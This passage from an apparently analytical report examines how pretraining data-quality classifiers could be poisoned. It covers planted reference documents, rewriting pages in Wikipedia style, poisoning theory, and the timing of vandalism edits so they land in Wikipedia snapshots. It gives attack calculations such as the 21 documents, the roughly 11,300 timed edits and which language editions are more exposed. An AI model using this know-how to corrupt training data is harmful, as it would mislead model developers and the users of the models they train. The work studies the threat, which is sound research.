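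Gururangan and colleagues used the classifier to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as factual and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference in the scores. Someone who wants false articles in the training data may therefore not need to poison this kind of filter, provided the articles read like news. Poisoning would be more useful to people whose pages now score badly, such as the owners of online shops.

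In an experiment with 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the classifier's scores depended little on the quality of the writing. They correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored 0.67 higher than essays on the baseline question, while a high grade from the examiners was associated with a rise of only 0.03. This is what one would expect from a model that mostly counts words, since good and bad essays on advertising use much the same vocabulary.

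A classifier can also learn an accidental property of its examples. Nait Saada and colleagues trained one using OpenOrca, a dataset of instructions and AI-written answers, most of them shorter than a typical web page. The classifier rated shorter documents higher, whereas the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt had favoured long articles. The bias disappeared only when the researchers both removed the long documents from OpenOrca and chose shorter negative examples, so that length no longer separated the two classes.

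A poisoner could use this by planting documents that share a property unrelated to their apparent subject. But a property like length distinguished most of OpenOrca from most of the crawl, and the classifier would probably rely much less on a property found in only 1% of the examples.

### The crawl limits what examples can do

A page can rank in the top tenth without looking much like the reference set, as long as most other pages look even less like it. In Lucy and colleagues' experiment, a page needed a score of about 0.43 to reach the top tenth with the classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages, but less than 0.06 with the one trained on Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia classifier's scores were accurate, text at its cut-off would be about sixteen times as common in the crawl as in Wikipedia.

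Nait Saada and colleagues tested the common belief that stricter filtering brings the kept text closer to the reference set. They filtered RedPajama-V2 with classifiers based on different reference sets, varied the fraction of text they kept, and trained a model with 350 million parameters on each selection. They then tested each model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on how well it predicted the text of the reference set.

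As the filters got stricter, the models generally answered more science questions correctly. But for four of the five reference sets, their predictions of the reference set improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that the kept text did not steadily get closer to that set. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a collection of text on specialist subjects, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

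To find out why, the researchers scored KnowledgePile's own documents with the classifier and split them by score into ten equal groups. As the filter became stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring group but became much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring group, the part of the reference set that the filter had in effect discarded. This group contained the documents most like ordinary web text.

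This follows from ranking pages by how much more common their kind of text is in the reference set than in the crawl. Call this ratio *r*(*x*), and let *τ* be its value at the cut-off. Nait Saada and colleagues show that the kept text is a reweighted version of the reference set, in which a document has a weight proportional to

$$w(x)=\begin{cases}1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x)\geq\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

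Suppose the cut-off is a ratio of about three quarters, which corresponds to the score of 0.43 above. If one kind of text makes up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the crawl, its ratio is 0.5 and the filter drops all of it. If another kind makes up 0.2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the crawl, its ratio is 2 and the filter keeps all of it, even though the first kind supplied ten times as many examples.

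This limits an attacker in two ways. Planting ordinary promotional copy would achieve little, because the crawl is already full of it and the negative examples cancel most of the effect. Unusual text is easier to promote, but few pages in the crawl contain it, so the attacker gains few pages. Under a plain cut-off, raising a page's score after it has passed also adds no more copies, although recipes such as Olmo 3's, which repeat the highest-scoring pages, are an exception. Nait Saada and colleagues did not test planted documents, so these limits are inferences from how the filter treats documents that were not planted.

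The fifth reference set, ARC-Easy itself, gave a different result. Stricter filtering steadily improved both predictions of ARC-Easy's text and answers to its questions. ARC-Easy is small and uniform, with about 2,250 documents. Apparently, a filter can select text that resembles its examples quite closely when they are all of one distinctive kind. This somewhat supports the idea that an attacker would do better with a narrow aim than a broad one, though planted text would share the reference set with many unrelated genuine examples.

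Nait Saada and colleagues also compared the usual filter with importance sampling, which picks pages so that their mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on ARC-Easy. The two methods should respond differently to poison. If planted text made up 1% of the reference set, a sampler that matched the set exactly would draw about 1% of its training text from similar pages. With a classifier and a cut-off, the share wouldn't be tied to that 1%, because the classifier might admit every similar page in the crawl or none of them.

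Discarding part of the reference set seems to help. In one experiment, the researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated that selection as a new, much larger reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its good examples, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages by that classifier's scores reached 53.8%. The reference set was more useful for filtering than as training text.

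Filters do not all remove the same junk. When Nait Saada and colleagues mapped pages by meaning, the tenths scored lowest by classifiers with different reference sets were quite far apart, while the middle groups were similar. Lucy and colleagues found more agreement about what to reject, but their reference sets had more in common, and one was partly a mixture of two others.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the score measures quality in a general sense. They made damaged datasets by scrambling the words in a varying share of documents. Models trained on less damaged text were often better at predicting heavily damaged text than models trained on the heavily damaged text itself. Selections ranked by the OpenOrca classifier did not show this pattern. They concluded that the classifier measures a narrower kind of quality, which has more to do with similarity in style or subject.

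### Rewriting pages to read like Wikipedia

The clearest evidence about style comes from an experiment that changed the pages instead of the examples. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random web pages from the FineWeb dataset in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within about 10% of the original length.

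The FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA scored both versions on the same scale of roughly 0 to 5. The last column shows how many pages rose from below the usual cut-off of 3 to above it.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
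| NVIDIA, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The crossing rates come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the mean scores don't show which figure is right. With either figure, FineWeb-Edu had the smallest rise in mean score but not the fewest crossings, because the number of crossings depends on how many pages start just below the cut-off. With a stricter cut-off of 4, about 1% of the rewritten pages still wrongly passed FineWeb-Edu.

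One published example is a customer's review of a cup of tea. The rewritten version, which has a heading and replaces "I" with "a user", scored 2.76, up from 0.52. A post inviting readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. Both remained below the cut-off of 3, so even large increases in score did not necessarily change the outcome. A lesson plan about binary code, which was already educational, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

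Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every area. Science pages scored among the highest both before and after rewriting.

This is evasion, but it shows that a classifier can respond to style when the facts stay the same. Poisoned examples might therefore teach it to favour a certain style, though nobody has tested this. Pages in that style on many subjects would then score higher, including pages the attacker does not own.

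Some of the increase may be deserved, because FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions award points for coherent text and a clear style, and rewriting can turn a messy page into an organised one. The researchers also relied on Qwen to follow its instructions, and they acknowledge that some rewritten pages contain errors.

These classifiers may score documents generously partly because the language model that graded their training examples did too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three human annotators score each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as that model, Llama 3.1 70B. The annotators' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages, because the researchers chose documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

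## How a small poisoned share moves the cut-off

An attacker who edits articles or posts on a forum might control only 1% of a classifier's good examples, or even 0.01%. Whether that is enough to get a class of pages past the filter depends largely on how common those pages are in the crawl. A short calculation shows how this works for an ideal classifier. The calculation is original to this report, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real filter.

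### The condition for an ideal classifier

As Nait Saada and colleagues note, an ideal classifier ranks pages by the ratio *r*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>crawl</sub>(*x*). Now suppose that a share *ε* of the reference set consists of planted documents, in which text like *x* has frequency *q*(*x*). The ratio becomes

$$r'(x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,r(x)+\varepsilon\,\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

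Every page loses a fraction *ε* of its old ratio, and pages that resemble the planted text gain something in return.

Suppose the attacker wants to promote miracle-cure sites, whose pages make up a fraction *m* of the crawl, and plants documents that are a representative sample of those pages. Each kind of text on those pages is then 1/*m* times as common among the planted documents as in the crawl, so a poisoned share *ε* adds *ε*/*m* to the ratio of every such page. If these sites account for one page in 100,000, a poisoned share of 0.01% adds 10 to each page's ratio.

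The cut-off can't be arbitrarily high, because the ratio averages at most 1 over the whole crawl. Multiplying each page's ratio by its frequency in the crawl gives back its frequency in the reference set, and those frequencies add up to no more than 1. If the filter keeps a fraction *k* of the crawl and all the kept pages have a ratio of at least *τ*, they alone contribute *kτ* to the average. So *kτ* ≤ 1, and the cut-off *τ* is at most 1/*k*. (This is Markov's inequality.) With a keep fraction of 10%, no page ever needs a ratio above 10. The whole target class therefore gets in if *ε*/*m* exceeds 1/*k*, or

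$$\varepsilon>\frac{m}{k}$$

The right-hand side is also the class's share of the filtered dataset once the filter admits the whole class. An attacker needs at most slightly more than 0.01% of the reference set to fill 0.01% of the filtered dataset.

*DCLM-baseline*, the dataset produced by the DCLM filter, holds about 3 billion documents and 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier kept 10% of pages, so it must have chosen from roughly 30 billion, and one in 100,000 of those is 300,000 pages. The condition requires a poisoned share above 0.01%, or at least 21 documents in a reference set of 200,000. With that many planted, an ideal classifier would admit all 300,000 pages, or around 400 million tokens if they are of average length.

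Just 21 planted positives can move the cut-off because they outnumber the target-class pages among the negatives by about ten to one. A random sample of 200,000 negative examples contains only about two such pages.

The limit of 1/*k* is also cautious, since real cut-offs can be far lower. *Zyda 2*, a dataset that includes pages from DCLM with their fastText scores, has a page that scored 0.0435. If that score were an accurate probability, the page's ratio would be about 0.045, some 220 times below the limit of 10. Putting a cut-off that low into the calculation gives a requirement of less than a tenth of a document. This absurd result arises because the formula assumes exact frequencies for every kind of text, whereas a real classifier has to learn them from examples and can't learn much about a class from one or two.

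### Most of the selection stays in place

Poisoning multiplies the ratio of every page outside the target class by the same factor, 1 − *ε*, so those pages keep their order. The only ones that drop out are those just above the cut-off that are displaced by newly admitted target-class pages. They make up at most a fraction *m* of the crawl, which in the example is 0.01% of the kept text.

A larger target class requires proportionally more poisoned documents. To make up a tenth of the kept text, a class of pages must be 1% of the crawl, and the condition then requires it to be 10% of the reference set, or 20,000 documents. The true requirement may be much lower. With an ideal classifier and the cut-off ratio of about 0.75 implied by Lucy and colleagues' Reddit-trained classifier, the class would need slightly more than 0.75% of the reference set, or at least 1,500 documents. That is still about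 a thousand times the number needed at the same cut-off for a class that makes up one page in 100,000.

Those documents would also have to cover the class evenly. If the planted text resembled only half of the target pages, the other half would gain nothing. To tilt the whole selection towards commercial writing, for example, an attacker would have to plant shop listings, reviews, newsletters and many other kinds of commercial text in roughly the same proportions as in the crawl.

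Planting text can't single out one class of good pages for removal either, because it lowers the ratios of all unrelated pages equally. To do that, an attacker would have to delete honest examples of that class from the reference source. If a kind of page has a ratio of 2 and the cut-off is 0.75, the attacker would need to delete about 63% of the matching text before the filter dropped those pages. On a site with many editors, deleting that much text seems harder to get away with than adding text.

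### Real classifiers dilute the poison

A proof in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) implies that fastText in effect only averages one weight per word or word pair, whereas the ideal classifier recognises the target class as a whole.

Suppose a page scores 0.5, and poisoning then raises the weight of a brand name from 0 to 10, a very high value. If the name appears twice in 500 words, the page's average weight rises by only 0.04 and its score goes to 0.51. If it appears twice in 20 words, the average rises by 1 and the score goes to 0.73. The 500-word page would have to use the name 50 times to gain as much.

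Most of the words on a target page also appear on many other pages, and planted examples have little influence on the weights of those words. A small word-count model illustrates this with 200,000 reference documents and 200,000 crawl documents, each 100 words long. The target page has 70 everyday words that are equally common in both collections, 25 different sales words such as "discount" and "shipping", and 5 product names that occur only in the target class. The attacker plants 21 documents with the same mix of words. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its count in the reference set to its count in the crawl sample, with 1 added to each count to avoid zeros.

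| Words on the page | Count of each in the crawl sample | Count of each in the reference set | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 everyday words | The same as in the reference set | Hardly changes | 0 | 0 |
| 25 sales words | 5,000 | 1,000, then 1,021 | −1.61 | −1.59 |
| 5 product names | 2 | 0, then 21 | −1.10 | 1.99 |
| Average for the page | | | −0.46 | −0.30 |

The product names go from a bad sign to a good one, but the sales words barely change, and there are five times as many of them. When the averages are converted to scores, the page rises from 0.39 to 0.43. An ideal classifier would have scored the same page at about 0.91. Real fastText weights come from training rather than a formula, so the exact numbers mean little, but the sales words should still dilute the effect of the product names.

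Rare features face other obstacles during training. Nait Saada and colleagues used logistic regression with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and set its strength to whatever gave the best accuracy on held-out documents. A couple of dozen odd examples would hardly affect that choice. Suppose the classifier minimises its average error measure (the logistic loss) plus *λ*/2 times the sum of the squared weights. For a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, setting the derivative to zero shows that its weight can't exceed

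$$w\leq\frac{f}{\lambda}$$

where *f* is the fraction of training documents that are positive and contain the feature. For 21 documents out of 400,000, *f* is about 0.005%. With *λ* at 0.0001, the planted feature's weight can't rise above roughly 0.5, while a word found in a tenth of the positive examples faces no practical limit. A weaker penalty would leave more room for the poison.

Short training has a similar effect. In five passes over the data, a word in 21 planted documents gets 105 positive updates, while a word in 20,000 of the 200,000 positive examples gets 100,000. If the weights start near zero and move a little at each update, the rare word may never reach the weight its frequencies justify.

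Some classifiers have no feature unique to the target pages. Nait Saada and colleagues represented each document by 384 numbers from sBert, a small language model that summarises meaning. A classifier with 384 weights, fitted to a large balanced sample, can't learn an exception for one product. Raising the target pages' scores requires changing weights that also affect the scores of many other pages.

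### Shared features carry the effect to other pages

In the word-count example, the attacker could cancel the penalty for using sales words by planting more documents. Raising each of those words to 5,000 occurrences in the reference set would take 4,000 documents, or 2% of the set, and would bring their weights to zero.

Pages from every other shop would also score higher, even though they have nothing to do with the attacker. If a sales word appears once on each page that uses it, 5,000 occurrences in the crawl sample correspond to 2.5% of all pages, or 750 million in a pool of 30 billion. The limit on displacement would then no longer apply, because it assumes that poisoning leaves pages outside the target class in their old order.

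This spill-over helps an attacker with a broad aim, because a few shared words or stylistic habits can shift the scores of pages on many subjects. It would hinder an attacker with a narrow aim if the filter keeps a fixed fraction of pages, because the other promoted pages compete for the same places.

Spill-over can also be accidental, because GPT-3's filter can put unrelated words in the same hash slot. If poisoning raises a slot's weight through one product name, every other word in that slot gets the higher weight too. But unpoisoned examples that contain those other words hold the weight down.

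### The Pareto rule and perplexity filters

GPT-3's Pareto rule has no fixed cut-off, so any increase in score makes a page more likely to be kept. The table below uses the same assumptions as before: 200,000 positive examples, as many negatives, an ideal classifier, and a target class that makes up one page in 100,000 and is absent from the clean reference set.

| Planted documents | Ratio for target pages | Score | Chance of being kept |
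|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.91 | 46% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.99 | 92% |

About 23 documents would get half of the class through. After that, each additional document has less effect, because the score can't go above 1. Every other page's score falls very slightly, but the newly admitted pages don't displace any others, so the filtered dataset grows a little unless the developer adjusts the rule to restore its original size.

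A perplexity filter works differently because it never compares the reference set with the crawl. An ideal language model trained on the poisoned set would give a page a probability of at least *ε* times *q*(*x*). For a page of *N* words, it follows from the definition of perplexity that

$$\text{perplexity}(x)\leq\varepsilon^{-1/N}\times\text{perplexity}_q(x)$$

where the last term is the perplexity under a model trained only on the planted text. With a poisoned share of 0.01% and a page of 500 words, the factor *ε*<sup>−1/*N*</sup> is only 1.02. Such a model would predict the target pages almost as well as a specialist would, since after a few words it could work out which kind of text it was reading.

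This formula doesn't include the size of the target class, so the poisoned share needed doesn't depend on how common the class is. The page still has to be predictable in absolute terms, so text full of unusual names and numbers may score badly even if the reference set contains many examples of it.

CCNet's model limits what poisoning can do, because it looks back only four words or word fragments, so its predictions can't take into account that a page is about miracle cures. Poisoning helps only where the last few words are distinctive. After common words such as "of the", the honest text in Wikipedia would far outweigh the planted text, and the prediction would hardly change. Suppose a page has a perplexity of 1,000, with each word or fragment having a probability of 0.001. If planted phrases raise the probability of a fifth of them to 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged, the perplexity falls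 to about 290.

### Random sampling thins the poison

The figure of 21 documents refers to the reference set, but attackers write to the source it is drawn from, and developers often use only a random part of that source. If a source has 7 million documents and the developer draws 200,000, each planted document has a 1 in 35 chance of selection. The attacker would have to plant 735 documents to expect 21 in the sample, and the chance of getting at least 21 would still be only slightly above 50%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,020 planted documents.

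Sampling doesn't change the share that the attacker needs, since 735 out of 7 million is the same 0.01%. But the number of documents needed depends on the size of the source instead of the size of the sample. Mixing sources raises that number further. If the poisoned source supplies only a third of the reference set, the attacker needs about 2,200 documents.

These figures assume documents made entirely of planted text. Someone who adds a 50-word paragraph to a 1,000-word article controls about 5% of that example. If the classifier counts words, an attacker would need 20 such edits to supply as many planted words as one wholly planted 1,000-word article, and the original text around each edit would strengthen other features.

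At the other extreme, a target class can be too rare for the sample to represent. A class that makes up one page in 10 million would probably be missing from 200,000 negative examples, and the classifier couldn't distinguish it from a class ten times rarer. The formula gives 0.2 of a planted document for the one-in-10-million class. In practice, the attacker would need enough examples for the classifier to learn from, and the mathematics of an ideal classifier doesn't determine that number.

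### Results on poisoning groups and linear classifiers

Researchers have proved related results for ordinary classifiers, though not for web filters. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who wants a classifier to get one group of inputs wrong while its other predictions stay the same. They measured target damage, the extra error inside the group, and collateral damage, the extra error outside it. An attacker who wants a filter to admit one class of pages has much the same goal.

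Their theorem concerns data that fall into separate groups. The learner knows which group each example belongs to and labels each group by majority vote. The attacker copies the examples from the smallest group and gives them the opposite label, and the learner cannot tell which labels are genuine. If the smallest group makes up a share *α* of the data and there are *n* training examples, fewer than 2*αn* poisoned examples are enough for this attack, with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−*αn*/2</sup>. In one case they give, with 1,000 training examples and a smallest group of 1%, 20 poisoned examples are enough with probability over 99%.

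Target-like pages planted in a reference source automatically get the opposite label. In a training set of 400,000 documents that contains two genuine pages of the target class, the theorem would require fewer than four planted pages, though it guarantees success with a probability of only 63%. This is fewer than 21 because a majority vote requires a ratio of just over 1, whereas the cut-off for the top 10% could require a ratio as high as 10.

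But web pages don't come in separate groups, and a linear classifier shares its weights among all of them. Jagielski and colleagues accept that their theorem may not hold in practice. In their experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members. Larger models were generally easier to attack, perhaps because they learn more specific rules for each group. If the same holds for quality classifiers, a large neural network might learn a narrow poisoned exception that fastText would average away.

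The Lethal Dose Conjecture is a broader claim that covers any learner. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as saying that a training set of *N* examples can tolerate on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones, where *n* is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get the target right. If a learner had to see at least one page of the target class, and such pages made up one in 200,000 training examples, a set of 400,000 would tolerate only a handful of poisoned ones. The set would tolerate more if the learner could judge the page from its resemblance to more common kinds.

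For linear models, there is also a proven minimum. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, consider an attacker who knows the training data and wants to produce a particular poisoned model, *θ<sub>p</sub>*. Leaving out the terms for regularisation, the number of poisoned examples must be at least

$$\frac{L(\theta_p)-L(\theta)}{\max_{x,y}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\right]}$$

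for every competing model *θ*. Here *L* is a model's total loss on the clean data, and *ℓ* is its loss on one example. The numerator is how much worse the poisoned model fits the clean data than its competitor does. The denominator is the most that a single planted example can do to make up the difference.

This helps explain why a narrow attack needs fewer planted examples. A classifier that wrongly gives high scores to pages about one rare product fits the unpoisoned examples nearly as well as the clean classifier does, so the numerator is small. A classifier that gives high scores to sales language in general misjudges many crawl pages, and the attacker needs enough planted examples to outweigh all of them.

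An attack can still need many poisoned examples. Suya and colleagues tested linear models that predict income from census data, with 15,682 training examples. They chose three groups of low earners and tried to make the model label everyone in a group as a high earner. This took about 1,600 to 2,400 poisoned examples, or 10% to 15% of the clean training set. For one type of model they could compute the minimum number needed, and the attacks used only 12% to 16% more. A filter poisoner might need fewer, because these groups were much larger than one page in 100,000 and the poisoner doesn't have to change every label in the target group. Even so, 21 documents looks optimistic for a linear classifier whose target shares most of its features with other pages.

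The 2023 paper looks at attackers who want to raise the overall error, which is closer to shifting the whole selection. Suya and colleagues prove that, even under the best possible attack, a linear classifier's error rate can't exceed

$$L(h_c)+\varepsilon\,\ell_M\!\left(\text{Size}(\mathcal{C})\right)$$

In this formula, *L*(*h<sub>c</sub>*) is the clean classifier's average loss and *ε* is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Size(𝒞) is the greatest distance between any two examples the attacker may submit, measured along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes. The function *ℓ<sub>M</sub>* turns that distance into a loss. A linear classifier is therefore hard to poison when its two classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can't submit very extreme examples.

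These conditions vary widely between datasets. With a poisoned share of 3%, the best known attacks raised the error by less than 3 percentage points for some pairs of handwritten digits, but by over 30 points for a spam filter trained on Enron emails. Accuracy on clean data did not predict how much damage poisoning would do. When the researchers removed the emails closest to the decision boundary, the spam filter's initial error fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, yet poisoning still raised it by 33 points. High accuracy in a quality classifier, such as Gururangan and colleagues' rebuilt GPT-3 filter, is therefore not evidence that it would withstand poisoning.

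The attackers in these tests were stronger than a reference poisoner. They knew the whole training set and could add examples to either class, while someone who edits Wikipedia can add only positive examples and has to write them as text. An upper limit on overall error proved for the stronger attacker also holds for the weaker one, but it gives little protection against a narrow attack. A filter can misjudge every page in a category that makes up one in 100,000 pages and still have almost the same overall error rate as an unpoisoned filter.

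## Planting text in Wikipedia and in the pages it cites

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. To influence a classifier, planted text must therefore get into a snapshot before volunteers notice it, or look good enough that they leave it alone. Some filters learn from the pages Wikipedia cites rather than from its articles. An attacker can influence those filters by adding a citation or taking over a page that Wikipedia already cites.

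### Editing an article just before its turn

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so dataset builders download its official snapshots, known as dumps. In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the job took nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict when a program would reach a given article. Someone who edited the article just before that could get the edit into the snapshot, even if volunteers reverted it ten minutes later.

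Wikimedia did not publish the time at which it copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues inferred it from edit histories. Wikimedia must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the snapshot and before the first edit that is missing. Those two edits are often days apart, but neighbouring articles narrow the range because Wikimedia's program copies articles in order. If the copy of article 500 includes an edit from 14:05 and the copy of article 520 lacks an edit from 14:30, the program must have copied article 510 between those two times. The researchers fitted a straight line through these ranges to estimate a time for every article, and the estimates were off by no more than 27 minutes on average.

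Each snapshot ran at nearly the same speed as the one before, and Wikimedia published live statistics that showed when it started. The predicted time for article *i* in the next snapshot is therefore

$$\hat t_i=t_0+\left(\hat t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}}\right)$$

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the start of the new snapshot, and the terms in brackets are the article's estimated time in the previous snapshot and the start of that snapshot. If the program reached an article seven hours into the last snapshot, it should reach it about seven hours into the next. Most predictions came within about 30 minutes of the time that the researchers later worked out for the new snapshot.

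The researchers also needed to know how long bad edits last. Planting some and timing their removal would have given the most accurate answer, but the researchers considered that unethical and made no edits. They took every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by searching editors' comments for phrases typical of them. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which understates how long bad text survives if it came from an earlier edit. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% took more than an hour. Allowing for both sources of error in the timing, an attacker could on average place an edit within an hour of the copy, so a fair number of edits would survive long enough to be included.

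To estimate how many, Carlini and colleagues calculated

$$A(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left(1-p_{\text{rev}}\!\left(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}}\right)\right)\cdot\mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat t_i+a\leq t_i^{\text{low}}\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of articles, and *t*<sup>low</sup> and *t*<sup>high</sup> are the earliest and latest times at which the program could have copied article *i*. The attacker edits each article at its predicted time plus an adjustment *a*, which moves all the edits earlier or later. The last factor is 1 if the edit comes before *t*<sup>low</sup> and 0 otherwise, and *p*<sub>rev</sub> is the chance that volunteers revert the edit before *t*<sup>high</sup>. With the best choice of *a*, the result is 0.065, so someone who made one timed edit to every English article would get at least 6.5% of the edits into the snapshot. This is much lower than 32% because an edit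 counts only if it precedes the earliest possible copying time and survives until the latest.

Timing makes a large difference to whether an edit gets into a Wikipedia snapshot. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. With two snapshots a month, an edit made at a random time and lasting 2.5 hours would have about a 0.7% chance of appearing in one.

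The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on IP addresses, which the researchers say would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They also chose *a* with hindsight. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could restore an edit each time it was reverted.

Limits and bans matter a great deal for reference poisoning because it needs many documents. In the earlier example, an attacker had to plant 735 whole documents to expect 21 in the reference set. At a success rate of 6.5%, that would take about 11,300 timed edits, each replacing an entire article, or about eight edits a minute if the snapshot takes a day. Adding short paragraphs to existing articles would take many more edits. Poisoning a language model through a handful of articles on one subject looks far more practical than poisoning a classifier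 this way, at least in English.

Smaller editions are often easier targets. Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found 22 of them more vulnerable than English. The share of edits that would end up in the copy ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Copying a small edition takes less time and the speed varies less, so an attacker can better predict when a page will be copied. Some of the lowest figures, such as Slovak and Slovenian, may reflect the cautious method more than real safety, because infrequent edits make copying times harder to estimate precisely. The same caveat about limits and bans applies to all of these editions.

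An attacker also needs fewer edits to have the same effect through a small Wikipedia edition. If a developer used every article in a small edition as a good example, an attacker could expect to plant 21 whole articles with about 256 timed edits at the median rate. That much vandalism would still be conspicuous on a small wiki, but only if someone were monitoring it.

### How Wikimedia makes its copies in 2026

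In January 2026, after those measurements, Wikimedia dropped the second monthly snapshot and began publishing a new set of files, MediaWiki Content File Exports, alongside the old dumps. The ticket for this change on its public work tracker is Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now labels the old XML dumps as deprecated and directs people to the new exports.

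The new system reads from an internal table that holds the current text of every page on every Wikimedia site, instead of working through the live articles one by one as before. The foundation updates this table daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025), and the export starts on the 1st of the month (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, 2025). In a test run, exporting the English edition with its full editing history took about 26 hours.

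The new exports probably change the timing attack without ruling it out. If an export uses the table as it stood after a particular daily update, every article would have roughly the same deadline, regardless of its place in the queue or how long the export takes. An attacker would not have to predict thousands of separate times but would have to make all the edits in the same short period, when limits on editing speed would be most restrictive and volunteers would be most likely to notice a burst of odd changes. This is an inference from the design, and no published study appears to have measured how well timed edits would work against the new exports.

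The old method also survives in part. One of the old files, pages-articles, contains the text of articles without discussion pages or editing history, which makes it convenient for building a dataset. When users asked about it in early 2026, an engineer replied that there was no plan to remove it. If Wikimedia still produces that file in a predictable order, the original attack should still work against it, though once a month instead of twice. Wikimedia hopes to switch off the old XML system eventually, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. Its engineers gave simpler code and greater reliability as the main goals of the new export, so any protection against timed edits would be a side effect.

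Some developers may not use the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers bulk copies on a schedule that the customer controls and that an outsider would have no obvious way to learn. It also offers a live stream of every change. A developer who used the stream to keep a copy up to date would receive the vandalism and then its reversion, unless they froze the copy between the two.

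### Edits that nobody reverts

An edit that volunteers accept doesn't have to be timed to a snapshot, because it will be in the next one and the one after that, whichever system produces them, and in Enterprise customers' copies too. In Carlini and colleagues' English data, about half of reversions came within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a bad edit that lasts a day has already lasted longer than most that are reverted. The researchers warn that snapshots would be hard to protect against someone who, over a long period, made small changes that looked valid to human reviewers.

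Planting text in Wikipedia and the pages it cites may be better suited to poisoning a quality classifier than to most attacks on language models. To make a model repeat a false claim, an attacker has to get that claim past people who check facts. But a classifier trained on Wikipedia learns mostly from topic, vocabulary and style, so the planted text could be entirely true. Accurate, properly referenced paragraphs about a family of products would teach the classifier some of the words that appear on the sellers' websites.

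However, Wikipedia editors remove promotional language, even when the facts are correct. Edits that last could therefore add the product names from the earlier word-count example, but very little of the sales language that kept the shop page's score low. Such edits seem better suited to raising the scores of pages that already read somewhat like an encyclopedia, such as politically slanted articles.

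There is some evidence of people working together to get edits accepted. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), a study by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue with the company CASM Technology, examined accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and that Wikipedia had later blocked. The researchers mapped the other pages these accounts had edited, and the pattern suggested that some people had divided their edits to similar pages among several accounts to avoid detection. Because the study covered only accounts that Wikipedia had caught, it can't show how many others succeeded. The obvious target of such edits is the article's readers, and nothing in the study suggests an interest in training data.

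Language models have made it easy to write large amounts of plausible text, and English Wikipedia has tightened its rules in response. On March 20, 2026, its volunteers adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had banned only new articles generated from scratch (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). The new rule, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), has two exceptions. Editors may use a language model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they check the result and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other-language Wikipedias into English, subject to further guidance.

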